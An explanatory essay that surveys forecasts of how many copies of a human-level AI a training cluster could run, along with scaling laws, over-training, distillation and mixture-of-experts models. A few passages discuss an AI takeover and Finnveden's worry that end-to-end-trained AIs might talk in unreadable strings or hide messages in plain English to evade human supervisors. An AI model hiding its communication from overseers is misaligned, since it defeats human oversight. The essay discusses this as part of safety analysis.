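Nardo showed in September 2022 that DeepMind's rule can lengthen or shorten a forecast, depending on which biological benchmark the forecaster uses. Forecasters should expect a longer wait for models with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, because the rule makes models grow more slowly, but a shorter wait for models that see as much data as people do. Nardo estimated a person's data at 100,000 words a day for 50 years, with two tokens per word. This comes to about 3.7 billion tokens (Nardo's printed total is hundreds of times too small), and GPT-3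 had already trained on about 80 times as many. The same rate over two million years of human evolution gives 146 trillion tokens, about a hundred times Chinchilla's training data.

Nardo listed eight topics on which to revise AI forecasts, including Bio Anchors. Nardo inferred that developers could improve their models without waiting for more compute, but would also use up the available text sooner, in December 2023 instead of May 2025 by Nardo's extrapolation. AI would master tasks with plentiful data first, and companies and governments with large private stores of text would gain an advantage. The other three topics are whether models do more than memorize, whether better algorithms will let them learn from less data, and whether the new scaling law gives a more pessimistic forecast for very large models than the old one.

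None of the eight is about the cost of running a model. Yet Nardo's comparison with PaLM implied a bigger saving in running costs than in training costs, and Nardo mentioned only the training saving.

### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky's June 2022 essay on Cold Takes focused on the number of copies. It estimated 300 million years of running time from two Bio Anchors figures, the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it, both adjusted for the case where transformative AI arrives early, around 2036. The running compute is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. The training compute is about ten times what the report expected to be affordable in 2036, and is near the 30th percentile of its estimates for models that learn from short tasks. Karnofsky wrote that the central assumptions would have given even more copies.

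Under DeepMind's rule, the compute-optimal model for the same training budget of 10³⁰ operations would have about 91 trillion parameters and train on 1.8 quadrillion tokens. Its token yield would be three times its training data, or 5.5 quadrillion tokens. If a copy working at human speed produces ten tokens per second, a round number used only for illustration, that is about 17 million years of work. This is still an enormous workforce, but it is one-eighteenth the size of Karnofsky's because each copy of the larger model takes 18 times as much compute to run.

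Karnofsky thought several hundred million copies would be only the starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had, so their number might soon reach billions. Even the initial population would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google.

Some readers asked where the computing power would come from, since a developer that rented its chips and spent 99 percent of its budget on training could afford to run only a hundredth of this number of copies. They were told that investors who had paid for a speculative project would gladly pay as much again once it worked, and that falling prices would soon make the copies affordable anyway.

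*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned whether anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers who all appeared within about a year, and whether most parts of the economy could use them. The author still found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and thought that an AI takeover did not depend on such large numbers.

### The objection from data

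The best reply to Karnofsky was a comment on LessWrong, a rationalist discussion site. The commenter had been suspicious of the gap between training and running costs, but largely accepted it after checking it by a different method. However, the check also suggested that the gap would stop growing.

By the commenter's rule, spending as much on running a model as on training it produces about as much text as the model saw in training, counting repeats. GPT-3 had trained on a large share of the text on the internet, so its developer could produce roughly another internet's worth of writing for the price of training. This would be very important if the writing were close to human quality. The rule also meant that the amount of writing a developer could produce for the price of training could grow only as fast as the training data.

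The commenter thought that developers could find at most 100 to 1,000 times more text than GPT-3 had used. Collecting more thoroughly from the web might provide a factor of 10, and private material, such as the emails and documents that technology companies store, another factor of 10 to 100. Compute could grow much more, by a factor of 10 to 100 from higher spending and perhaps another 1,000 from better hardware by 2036. After the text ran out, extra compute would go into larger models. The AI population would then grow very quickly for a few years and level off, while the quality of each copy's work kept rising. Bio Anchors, by contrast, implies that the population a training budget can support keeps growing as models become more capable.

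The comment's estimate is too low by a factor of three compared with the 3D rule, because it assumes that training on a token takes as much compute as generating one. The commenter allowed for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, for reasons such as specialized chips or slower methods of generating text, so the difference hardly affects the argument.

The timing is less certain. Under DeepMind's rule, data needs to grow only with the square root of compute, so a given stock of text lasts much longer. The table shows when developers who follow the rule would run out of text, for Nardo's limit of 3.2 trillion tokens and for both ends of the commenter's range. The last column again assumes ten tokens per second.

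| Text available | Training compute when it runs out | Token yield from then on | Years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 trillion tokens | 10 times GPT-3's | 9.6 trillion | 30,000 |
| 30 trillion tokens | 860 times GPT-3's | 90 trillion | 285,000 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 86,000 times GPT-3's | 900 trillion | 2.9 million |

Together, the commenter's forecasts for spending and hardware imply 10,000 to 100,000 times more compute by 2036. If the supply of text is at the low end of its range, the population of AI copies would level off long before then. At the high end, text would last about as long as the growth in compute, and the population might not level off before 2036. Even so, the largest workforce in the table is about a hundredth of Karnofsky's. By the 3D rule, a model whose training compute is enough to run AI copies for a combined 300 million years must have been trained on 100 million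 years' worth of material. At ten tokens per second, that is about 10,000 times as much text as Nardo thought was publicly available.

Text had not run out by the time of Epoch AI's analysis, which put the training data of modern models at around 10 trillion tokens. That is more than 30 times GPT-3's training data and three times Nardo's limit. The figure fits the explosion the commenter predicted, but is little evidence for or against the plateau.

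The commenter thought developers might get around the limit by training on the same text many times, say more than ten, or by having models write new training text. The commenter gave this a 30 percent chance of making a big difference, and a higher chance if the field moved back toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score.

Other, more doubtful readers expected that repeating training text would make models memorize it instead of learning from it, and that text written by an algorithm could hold no more information than the algorithm itself. DeepMind's experiments did not settle whether repetition would work, because Hoffmann and colleagues limited their findings to models trained on their data no more than once.

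ESRogs, a reader of Nardo's report, had a good answer to the worry about information. If developers test what a model writes and train only on what passes, the test adds information the model did not have. ESRogs compared this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, and expected most of the progress to come from finding good ways to generate and evaluate text.

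Developers later did much of what ESRogs described. They now use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that succeed. The commenter said this shift would raise the odds, so 30 percent looks too low in hindsight. The shift also makes the number of copies depend less on the supply of human-written text, since a developer can now spend more compute on training a model without finding more text or making the model larger. But models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each task takes more tokens.

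## The estimates of 2023: how many copies a training cluster could run

In 2023, three forecasters estimated the number of copies again, this time using DeepMind's rule. Karnofsky had taken the compute for training and for running from Bio Anchors as two separate guesses, but the three forecasters calculated both from the size of the model. They also converted the token yield from a total into a rate, because the number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast the chips process text.

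### Tokens per second

Lukas Finnveden (2023), in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, asked what happens when a developer finishes training a model and uses the same chips to run it. Finnveden then worked at Open Philanthropy. In the derivation below, N is the number of parameters, as before, m is the number of training tokens per parameter, and T is the length of the training run in seconds. (Finnveden's own letters are different.)

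1. Processing one token takes kN operations. In theory k is 2, but it is higher in practice because chips are idle part of the time.
2. The model trains on mN tokens. DeepMind's rule sets m at 20.
3. Training on a token takes three times as much compute as processing it, so the whole run takes 3 × kN × mN, or 3kmN², operations.
4. The cluster does this in T seconds, so it performs 3kmN² / T operations per second.
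5. Running the model takes kN operations per token, so the same cluster can process (3kmN² / T) / kN tokens per second, which comes to

3mN / T

The k cancels out, so idle time does not affect the result as long as it is the same in training and in use. Since mN is the number of training tokens, D, the formula equals the token yield, 3D, divided by the length of the training run. A cluster that takes a year to train on a body of text can process three times as much text in the following year.

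The formula implies that the larger the model, the more copies its training cluster can run. Larger models take more compute to run, but under DeepMind's rule, running compute grows only in proportion to the model's size, while training compute grows with the square of its size. For a model with 100 trillion parameters and a year of training, Finnveden estimates that the cluster could run the model at about 200 million tokens per second in total, and for one ten times larger, about 2 billion.

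Finnveden also allows for tasks that are slow to learn. A language model in pre-training gets feedback on every token, but a model learning to run experiments might get feedback only after an hour's work. If each training example takes as much processing as H tokens, training takes H times as much compute but running the finished model takes no more, so the training cluster can run H times as many copies. In the main estimate, H is 1.

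### A quarter of the world's chips

Finnveden put the world's AI chips at about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second and imagined that a quarter of them, 10²¹ operations per second, trained one model for a year. With chips running at half their advertised speed, k is 4. A year is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the training run takes 3 × 10²⁸ operations, and

3 × 4 × 20 × N² = 3 × 10²⁸

N ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³

The model has 11 trillion parameters. Running it on the same chips gives

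10²¹ / (4 × 1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 23 million tokens per second

(The last line of the post's calculation has 1.6 × 10¹³ instead of 1.1 × 10¹³, which must be a slip, since it would give only 16 million tokens per second.) If each stream of text runs at 50 tokens per second, the cluster could run 460,000 streams, which Finnveden rounds to 500,000.

The inputs are rough. Finnveden thought a quarter of the world's compute was probably too much, because many chips have too little memory to run such a large model. But some chips unsuitable for training could still run it. Storing the weights at lower precision would also let the same hardware run more copies, as would distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). The model would need 220 trillion training tokens, so the estimate also assumes that developers overcome the shortage of text, which one of Karnofsky's readers expected to halt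 the growth in copies.

Finnveden called 23 million tokens per second a rough lower bound for any human-level model the world can afford to train. The table shows why, using the same assumptions for smaller clusters. (Without rounding along the way, the result is closer to 22 million.)

| Training cluster, operations per second | Parameters | Tokens per second on the training cluster | Tokens per second on a quarter of the world's chips |
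|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 110 billion | 220,000 | 2.2 billion |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 million | 220 million |
| 10²¹ | 11 trillion | 22 million | 22 million |

If human-level AI takes a smaller training run, most of the world's chips are available to run it, and each copy is cheap to run. If it takes a larger run than the one in the last row, the training cluster alone can process more than 22 million tokens per second.

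The third column shows that more efficient methods can reduce the number of copies a developer can run when human-level AI arrives. On a fixed set of chips, they increase the number, because each copy takes less compute. But they can also bring human-level AI sooner and from a smaller training run, and then the developer has fewer chips when it arrives. Suppose a new method achieves human-level performance with a model a tenth of the size, trained on a tenth of the text. Each copy takes a tenth of the compute to run, but training takes only a hundredth. A cluster that does this training in the same time is a hundredth of the size, so it can run a tenth as many copies of the smaller model as the larger cluster could have run of the larger model.

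Since the rate is 3D / T, a new method increases the number of copies on the training cluster only if it trains the model on more text or in less time. Under DeepMind's result, a compute-optimal model that matches Gopher's loss trains on about three times as much text as Gopher did. A method that let models learn as much from less text would reduce the number of copies, and Finnveden's lower bound assumes that nobody finds a very good method of this kind.

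A developer with a small cluster could still end up with an enormous number of copies, but only by getting hold of other people's chips. Finnveden expected this to happen, whether the developer bought more chips, sold the software to people who had them, or lost it to a government.

### 1.8 million years of work

In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a forecast for GPT2030, a hypothetical large model of 2030. Steinhardt expressed the number of copies in years of human work, starting with GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and a forward pass, which produces one token, takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the training compute would cover about 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes.

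To convert this to years, Steinhardt assumed that people think at 380 words per minute, or about 507 tokens per minute if three words make four tokens. At that speed, a person would need about 3,400 years of nonstop thinking to produce 9 × 10¹¹ tokens.

The figure of 380 words per minute comes from research on inner speech and counts the words in the clipped phrases people think in. The same thoughts would come to about 4,200 words per minute if spelled out in full sentences. Steinhardt preferred the lower number because it is close to people's reading and listening speeds. The higher number would reduce GPT-3's 3,400 years to about 300.

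Chinchilla's token yield of 4.2 trillion comes to about 15,800 years by the same conversion. Gopher's comes to about 3,400 years, the same as GPT-3's, because Gopher and GPT-3 were both trained on 300 billion tokens.

Steinhardt's projection for 2030 has four steps:

1. One forecast, based on past trends, put the largest training run of 2030 at 4.7 × 10²⁸ operations. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected 2.3 × 10²⁷. Steinhardt took the geometric mean, about 10²⁸, which is 33,000 times GPT-3's training compute.
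2. Under DeepMind's rule, the token yield grows with the square root of training compute, or about 180-fold. This turns 3,400 years into 620,000.
3. GPT-3 was about four times too large for its training compute. Correcting this multiplies the result by four, to 2.5 million years.
4. Developers might run short of text. If they could use only high-quality text, their datasets would grow just eightfold by 2030. If models wrote their own training text, each training example would take more compute, and the yield could grow 300-fold. Steinhardt settled on a growth of about 100-fold.

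Steinhardt's final estimate was 1.8 million years, with even odds that the true number would fall between 0.4 million and 10 million. Growth of exactly 100-fold would give 1.4 million, so he must have used a factor nearer 130, but the difference is tiny compared with the range.

Steinhardt also expected each copy to work five times as fast as a person, and concluded that GPT2030 could do the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that about 40 million people working 2,000 hours a year would match this pace. The German labor force is about 44 million.

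But faster copies don't get the work done sooner unless there are more chips. The cluster can process a limited number of tokens per second, and a copy that runs five times as fast uses five times as many. Steinhardt assumed elsewhere that training would take at most 1.2 years. If it took that long, the training cluster would need just as long to do 1.8 million years of work, and finishing in 2.4 months would take six times as many chips. The training cluster alone could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, day and night, equivalent to about 6.6 million full-time workers. Steinhardt thought a developer with a strong enough reason might run ten times as many copies by acquiring more compute.

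### Davidson's larger numbers

Tom Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk from September 2023, gave an example in which the chips used to train a human-level AI could perform 40 million forward passes per second. The leading laboratories, Davidson noted, had only hundreds of people working on their best systems. The three estimates are close once they are in the same units:

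| Estimate | Tokens per second | Copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 13 million | 1.5 million |
| Finnveden | 23 million | 2.7 million |
| Davidson | 40 million | 4.7 million |

The agreement among these three estimates is only weak evidence that they are right. All three use the same basic method of dividing training compute by running compute, and Finnveden and Davidson were colleagues who commented on each other's work.

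Davidson cautioned that the first AI able to do all of a researcher's work might need a thousand forward passes to match one second of human thought. The 40 million passes per second would then be equivalent to 40,000 people, still far more than any laboratory employed. Davidson expected later systems to need only a few passes.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy builds a much larger model of the economy on top of Bio Anchors to estimate how long it will take to get from AI that could do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. In the model, AI takes over a task only when it is good enough to do it and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it now. The second condition rarely delays automation, partly because the model doesn't restrict AI to the training cluster. Once investors realize what AI is worth, the share of the world's compute that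 runs AIs for software research quickly rises to about 20 percent.

Another reason is the size of the training runs, since a larger run supports more copies. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI to do all cognitive work would take 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020. That is 100 million times as many as in Steinhardt's training run for 2030, though better algorithms would reduce the number before anyone attempted the training.

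Cotra and Davidson arrived at larger numbers than Steinhardt, and the size of the training run explains more of the difference than the shortage of text does. Steinhardt guessed that the main reason was how they treated the shortage, but Steinhardt's own adjustment for it only lowered the estimate from 2.5 million years to 1.8 million. Karnofsky's figure, which was based on Cotra's report, assumed a training run of 10³⁰ operations, and Steinhardt calculated that a run of that size would yield about 18 million years. Most of the rest of the gap comes from Karnofsky's assumption that each copy would take less compute to run. Cotra and Davidson also considered the possibility that AI must learn from long tasks, which adds to the training compute but not to the running compute.

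Davidson was very unsure about the 10³⁶. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's summary of the report, says that if the median were about 10³¹, the probability of AI going from 20 percent of cognitive work to all of it in under a year would rise from about 25 to about 40 percent. A smaller training run means fewer copies on the training cluster, but developers would also be using only a small share of the world's chips when AI becomes valuable, so they could expand quickly by buying more.

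The number of copies could also grow without new chips if the copies found ways to run on less compute. In the Anthropic talk, Davidson imagined an AI that writes three research papers in three months and thereby halves the compute it needs, so that two copies can run on the same chips. If the next halving takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months, and progress speeds up. If it takes eight, they need four months, and progress slows down. Research on image-recognition algorithms suggested that the effort needed slightly less than doubled with each halving, which would just barely allow progress to accelerate. Davidson considered this weak evidence. He thought the strongest objection was that AI research depends on large experiments, which take weeks or months however many researchers there are.

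### Faster copies or more of them

Millions of copies are most useful for work that can be split into millions of parts. Finnveden doubted that many tasks can be split this way, and so asked whether a developer could run fewer copies at a higher speed.

The obstacle is the time chips spend reading the weights from memory. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, Steinhardt calculated how much time a developer can save by dividing the weights among many chips. In one example, a single A100 takes about 25 microseconds to process a layer of a small model for a batch of 256 inputs, while four A100s, each holding a quarter of the layer, take about 6.

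Adding chips keeps increasing speed until each chip has so little to compute that it spends most of its time reading memory or waiting for the network. For a large model on A100s, this happens at between 500 and 2,000 chips. Steinhardt calculated that Chinchilla could then produce a token in 0.7 milliseconds, or about 1,400 tokens per second.

A developer who wants still more speed has to waste some of the chips' capacity. Suppose the developer makes the batch k times smaller and also makes each chip's block of weights k times smaller in both height and width. (This k has nothing to do with Finnveden's.) Each chip then has k³ times less work to do. It works at only 1/k of its former efficiency, so it finishes k² times sooner. The total output of the cluster falls by a factor of k, and one fast stream replaces k³ slow ones. Applied to Finnveden's 23 million tokens per second, the tradeoff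 looks like this:

| k | Tokens per second in each stream | Compared with human thought | Streams | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6 times as fast | 460,000 | 23 million |
| 2 | 200 | 24 times as fast | 58,000 | 11.5 million |
| 5 | 1,250 | 150 times as fast | 3,700 | 4.6 million |

The tradeoff ends when network and memory delays, a microsecond or two per step, make up most of the total time.

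Faster chips don't always produce faster streams. In Steinhardt's formula, when the network is not the bottleneck, the time per step is proportional to the square of the chip's arithmetic speed divided by the cube of its memory speed. Doubling only the arithmetic speed makes each stream four times slower at full efficiency, because the chip needs larger blocks and batches to be fully used. Doubling only the memory speed makes each stream eight times faster.

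Real systems were much slower than the theory predicted. Steinhardt later warned that the numbers could be off by up to a factor of ten. Finnveden found that the best published result for PaLM was 29 milliseconds per token, or 34 tokens per second. PaLM has about one and a half times as many layers as Chinchilla, and layers must run one after another, but that explains only a small part of the difference. OpenAI's GPT-4 typically delivered 20 tokens per second or less. Finnveden couldn't tell whether future models would be faster, because better hardware would speed them up and additional layers would slow them down. A later review of Finnveden's post on LessWrong reported that 100 tokens per second had become common for the best models, and that specialized chips could run a 405-billion-parameter model at about 1,000 tokens per second.

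A model can read faster than it writes, because it can process all the text it is given at once. Finnveden pointed out that an AI could therefore split into ten copies, have each follow a different line of thought, and then read all ten results almost instantly before splitting again.

### Many mediocre AIs before a brilliant one

Finnveden used the estimate to argue that AI must overtake human researchers while each token is still worth much less than one second of a researcher's thinking. If the world can always generate at least 23 million tokens per second with its best model, then AI produces far more tokens each second than there are AI researchers at work. By the time a token is worth as much as a second of a researcher's thinking, AI will therefore be doing nearly all AI research.

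How much less depends on the number of researchers. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* estimates that the world's AI researchers do nearly 200 years of work per day, so on average roughly 70,000 of them are working at any moment. With all 23 million tokens per second going into AI research, the cluster would match them if each token were worth about a three-hundredth of a second of human thought.

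The first AI systems to transform research would therefore be mediocre by the standard of human experts, or good only at particular things, and would make up for it in quantity. They might think about a problem for much longer than a person would need, split it into small pieces for other copies, or generate a huge number of solutions and pick the best, though a user might see only one very clever AI.

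Finnveden thought this would be safer than getting the same amount of work from a few brilliant systems. If each step is simple, people can follow the output, and a dangerous plan would have to pass through many steps that a human supervisor could understand. The main threat to this oversight is end-to-end training, in which developers reward a whole group of AIs, or one AI's long train of thought, only for the final result. The AIs might then learn to communicate in strings of numbers that people can't read, or to hide messages in ordinary English.

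Finnveden still saw reasons for hope. Large groups of AIs are expensive to run, so developers can't afford much end-to-end training on them, and might do nearly as well by training each part separately and keeping its output readable. Even if the AIs drifted away from normal English, their language would probably still be easier to interpret than the inside of a neural network.

Developers could also train the AIs only to recommend actions, and have people judge each recommendation by thinking it through instead of trying it out. This gives the AIs no incentive to change the world, beyond making suggestions that people approve of. It should work unusually well for groups of mediocre AIs, because if simple steps led to a good suggestion, someone can usually explain in simple steps why it is good. But it is a serious handicap, since a developer who followed this method strictly would have to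 judge an AI's code without running it. It also doesn't guarantee that the AIs' real goals match the ones they were trained on.

Even if all this is right, the safer period might be short. Finnveden expected much more capable AI to follow soon afterward, so the mediocre AIs would help only if people used them to gain time or advance safety research.

The argument also assumes that quantity can make up for quality. If a million mediocre researchers can't do what one good one can, people will keep doing most of the important research until AI becomes good enough, and AI will then overtake them by a huge margin. Finnveden was more worried that AI has different strengths from people. On subjects where AI is far better than any human, supervisors might not be able to follow even a single step, and developers might have to reward results to get its best work. Or AI might take over one task at a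 time, doing each about as well as a person from the start, so there would never be a period when crowds of weak AIs did the work of experts. Finnveden later conceded that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, had probably had enough end-to-end training to end the hope that developers would avoid it. Finnveden still expected people to be able to read most of what such models wrote.

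## Models smaller than compute-optimal, 2023 to 2026

Meta trained the smallest of its first Llama models, a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2023, on 1 trillion tokens, or about 140 tokens per parameter. The forecasters of 2023 still assumed that developers would follow DeepMind's rule and train on about 20.

DeepMind's rule minimizes the cost of training a model but leaves out the cost of running it afterward. A developer who expects many users can lower the total cost by over-training, which means training a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal. Training then costs more than it would for a compute-optimal model of the same quality, but each token the model processes for a user costs less.

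### Counting the users' tokens

How far a developer should go depends on how much people will use the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned this into a minimization problem. DeepMind had fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the model that takes the least compute over its lifetime,

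6ND + 2NS

where S is the number of tokens the model will process for users, including both their questions and its answers.

Making the model 1 percent smaller reduces this whole sum by 1 percent, while adding 1 percent more training text increases only the first term. So the more tokens a model serves, the cheaper it is to make up for lost size with extra text. At the best split,

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β × (1 + S / 3D)

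This is DeepMind's condition with one extra factor, where 3D is the token yield. The factor is 1 if the model has no users and 2 if it serves as many tokens as its yield. In the second case, the model should be small enough that its limited size adds about twice as much to the loss as its limited data does.

No general formula gives N and D directly, so Sardana and colleagues solved for them numerically. These are some of their results:

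| Compute-optimal model | Tokens served | Cheapest model with the same loss | Total compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 276 billion tokens | 200 billion | 5.4 billion parameters, 367 billion tokens | 2.6% |
| 30 billion parameters, 1.56 trillion tokens | 5 trillion | 16.4 billion parameters, 3.27 trillion tokens | 16% |
| 70 billion parameters, 4.26 trillion tokens | 10 trillion | 41.6 billion parameters, 7.92 trillion tokens | 12% |

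The compute savings are modest, and almost zero for a lightly used model. If the 70-billion-parameter model in the last row served only 2 trillion tokens, it would use 1.3 percent more compute than the best alternative.

But Sardana and colleagues used the faulty 2022 version of the loss formula, which is why their 70-billion-parameter model trains on three times as much text as Chinchilla did. The corrected formula gives these ways to reach Chinchilla's loss:

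| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Compute per token served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 1/2 |
| 17.5 billion | 30 trillion | 5.3 | 1/4 |
| Under about 11 billion | No amount is enough | | |

Halving Chinchilla's size requires extra training, but the compute saved in use makes up for it after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which is 25 days of use at the rate Altman gave for OpenAI. Over 10 trillion tokens, the half-size model takes 26 percent less compute in total than Chinchilla, and its size is almost exactly the best for that much use. Halving the size again requires much more training, and saves compute over the half-size model only after more than 60 trillion tokens.

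The savings are larger in money than in operations, because chips spend much of their time reading memory when they generate text. Sardana and colleagues also estimated costs assuming that chips run at 50 percent of their advertised speed in training and 1 percent when generating text. Under these assumptions, the 70-billion-parameter model that served 2 trillion tokens cost 36 percent more than the best alternative. To serve 10 trillion tokens, the cheapest choice was a model with 21.5 billion parameters and 27 trillion training tokens, which cut the total cost by 54 percent. A speed of 1 percent is realistic only with few simultaneous users, so a busy provider's savings should fall between the two sets of estimates.

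All of this relies on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted mostly to models with fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. To test higher ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, even for the smallest model at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and scores on a collection of tests improved too. But when they fitted the formula only to their runs with ordinary ratios, it overestimated how much the extra text would help in the long runs. Over-training therefore works, but the most extreme cases probably save less than the formula predicts.

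Developers have another reason to over-train if the model will make several attempts at each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes the number of attempts in the calculation and finds that the best model is much smaller and trained for much longer. A small model can make more attempts for the same compute, and the extra attempts partly make up for its weakness.

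### Chinchilla and Llama 3 8B

Meta increased the training text with each generation of Llama. By Sardana and colleagues' figures, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion. That is 1,875 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times DeepMind's ratio. Llama 3 8B took about as much compute to train as Chinchilla, which makes the two easy to compare:

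| | Chinchilla | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Operations per token | 140 billion | 16 billion |
| Token yield | 4.2 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Weights at 16 bits | 140 GB | 16 GB |

Meta's model took 22 percent more compute to train than Chinchilla, but it uses about a ninth as much compute per token and has almost eleven times the token yield. Chinchilla's yield was less than five times Gopher's.

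Unlike Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher, this one comes with lower quality. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for Llama 3 8B, against 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. A compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss as Llama 3 8B would have about 34 billion parameters and take less than a fifth as much compute to train. Meta's extra training compute is worth it only if the model serves more than about 11 trillion tokens. Anyone can download Llama 3, so Meta doesn't have to serve all those tokens itself, and much of the saving goes to the people who run the model.

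The prediction applies to models built with DeepMind's 2022 methods and trained on DeepMind's text. Small models have since improved much faster than the formula suggests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023 on MMLU, the test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. Longer training explains only part of this improvement. As Sardana and colleagues point out, successive Llama models also differed in their design and the quality of their text, so using the 2022 formula to explain the improvement overstates the effect of the amount of text.

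Li argues that small models have caught up in skills such as reasoning and following instructions, but not in knowledge. A better training method can improve a model's skills without adding parameters, but the model has to store a fact such as the year a particular bridge opened, because it can't work that out from anything else. Li cites research estimating that a model can store between 2 and 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold about 2 GB of facts, however long it trains.

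To test this, Li asked models of known size 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts. Across 100 open-weight models, newer ones answered no more accurately than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. An over-trained model may therefore be a good substitute for a larger one when it can look up facts, but not when it has to recall them.

### If text runs short

Over-training uses up text quickly. By the corrected formula, matching Chinchilla with a model a quarter of the size takes 21 times as much text. Sardana and colleagues assumed that developers could get as much text as they wanted. If they can't, the best model may be larger than compute-optimal instead of smaller.

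Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, studied how to use ever more compute when the amount of text is fixed. They recommend training larger models, going through the text more times, and combining the predictions of several models. Large models tend to memorize repeated text, but the researchers limited this with much stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing large. With these changes, the loss kept falling as compute increased, while older training methods gave worse results.

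Extrapolated to 5 trillion tokens of text and 10²⁹ operations of training compute, their law calls for roughly 1.75 quadrillion parameters, about 7,000 times the 250 billion that DeepMind's rule gives for that much text. Run with as much compute as its training used, such a model could process fewer than 30 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal model with the same compute and unlimited text could process about 1.7 quadrillion, or 60 times as many. So a shortage of text would greatly reduce the number of copies, as one of Karnofsky's readers had predicted in 2022. But this is a very long extrapolation, to ten times the compute that Steinhardt expected for the largest training run of 2030.

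Developers have not yet had to build larger models to make up for scarce text, as Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens show. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, adds that developers increasingly use models to write training text. Writing each token takes a lot of compute, so a developer can use a larger compute budget without making the model larger. When text is scarce, developers can therefore either build larger models or generate more text, and generating more text favors smaller models.

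### Shrinking a large model

A developer who wants a model that is cheap to run may do better to train a large one and then shrink it. DeepMind's researchers had little success compressing Gopher and the smaller models in its family, but two methods of shrinking models have since become common.

The first is distillation. In the simplest version, the large model writes text and the small model trains on it. In more complex versions, the small model learns to reproduce the probabilities the large model assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Erdil thinks OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models, though neither company has published how it made its model.

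A distilled model still has to train on a lot of text, so distillation doesn't replace over-training. It does affect the developer's costs and revenue, because the developer also has to pay for the large model but can use it to teach several smaller ones and sell access to it. This fits the way companies now release models in families. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, developers generally follow DeepMind's rule for the flagship and deliberately over-train the smaller models.

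The second method is to store the parameters at lower precision. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory and reduces quality only slightly. An A100 also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, according to Sardana and colleagues' figures. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits therefore needs about the same memory and time as a 35-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, without the 30 percent of extra training compute. At 4 bits, it needs as much memory as a 16-bit model a quarter of its size. Matching Chinchilla with a model that small would take more than five times the training compute.

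Lowering precision saves memory so cheaply that it makes sense to do it before over-training. But it works on small models too, so a developer already using 4 bits still has the same reasons to over-train. The savings are also limited, since each parameter needs at least about one bit. Together, the two methods weaken the case for training a small model from scratch on ordinary text, but not the case for serving one.

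### Mixtures of experts

In the dense models of 2022, the number of parameters determined how much arithmetic a model did per token, how much memory it needed and how large its file was. In a mixture-of-experts model, the total number of parameters still determines the memory and file size, but the arithmetic depends on the number of parameters used for each token. Most of the model's layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token.

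The model card for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. All but one of the model's 61 layers have 384 experts. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters, so the experts in those 60 layers total about 1 trillion. In each of these layers, a token uses eight experts picked by the router and one that every token uses, which makes about 24 billion active parameters across the 60 layers. The other 8 billion or so active parameters are in parts that process every token, such as those that compare it with the tokens before it.

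| | Chinchilla | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 70 billion | 32 billion |
| Operations per token | 140 billion | 64 billion |
| Weights at 16 bits | 140 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 35 GB | 500 GB |
| 80 GB chips needed at 4 bits, with 20% overhead | 1 | 8 |

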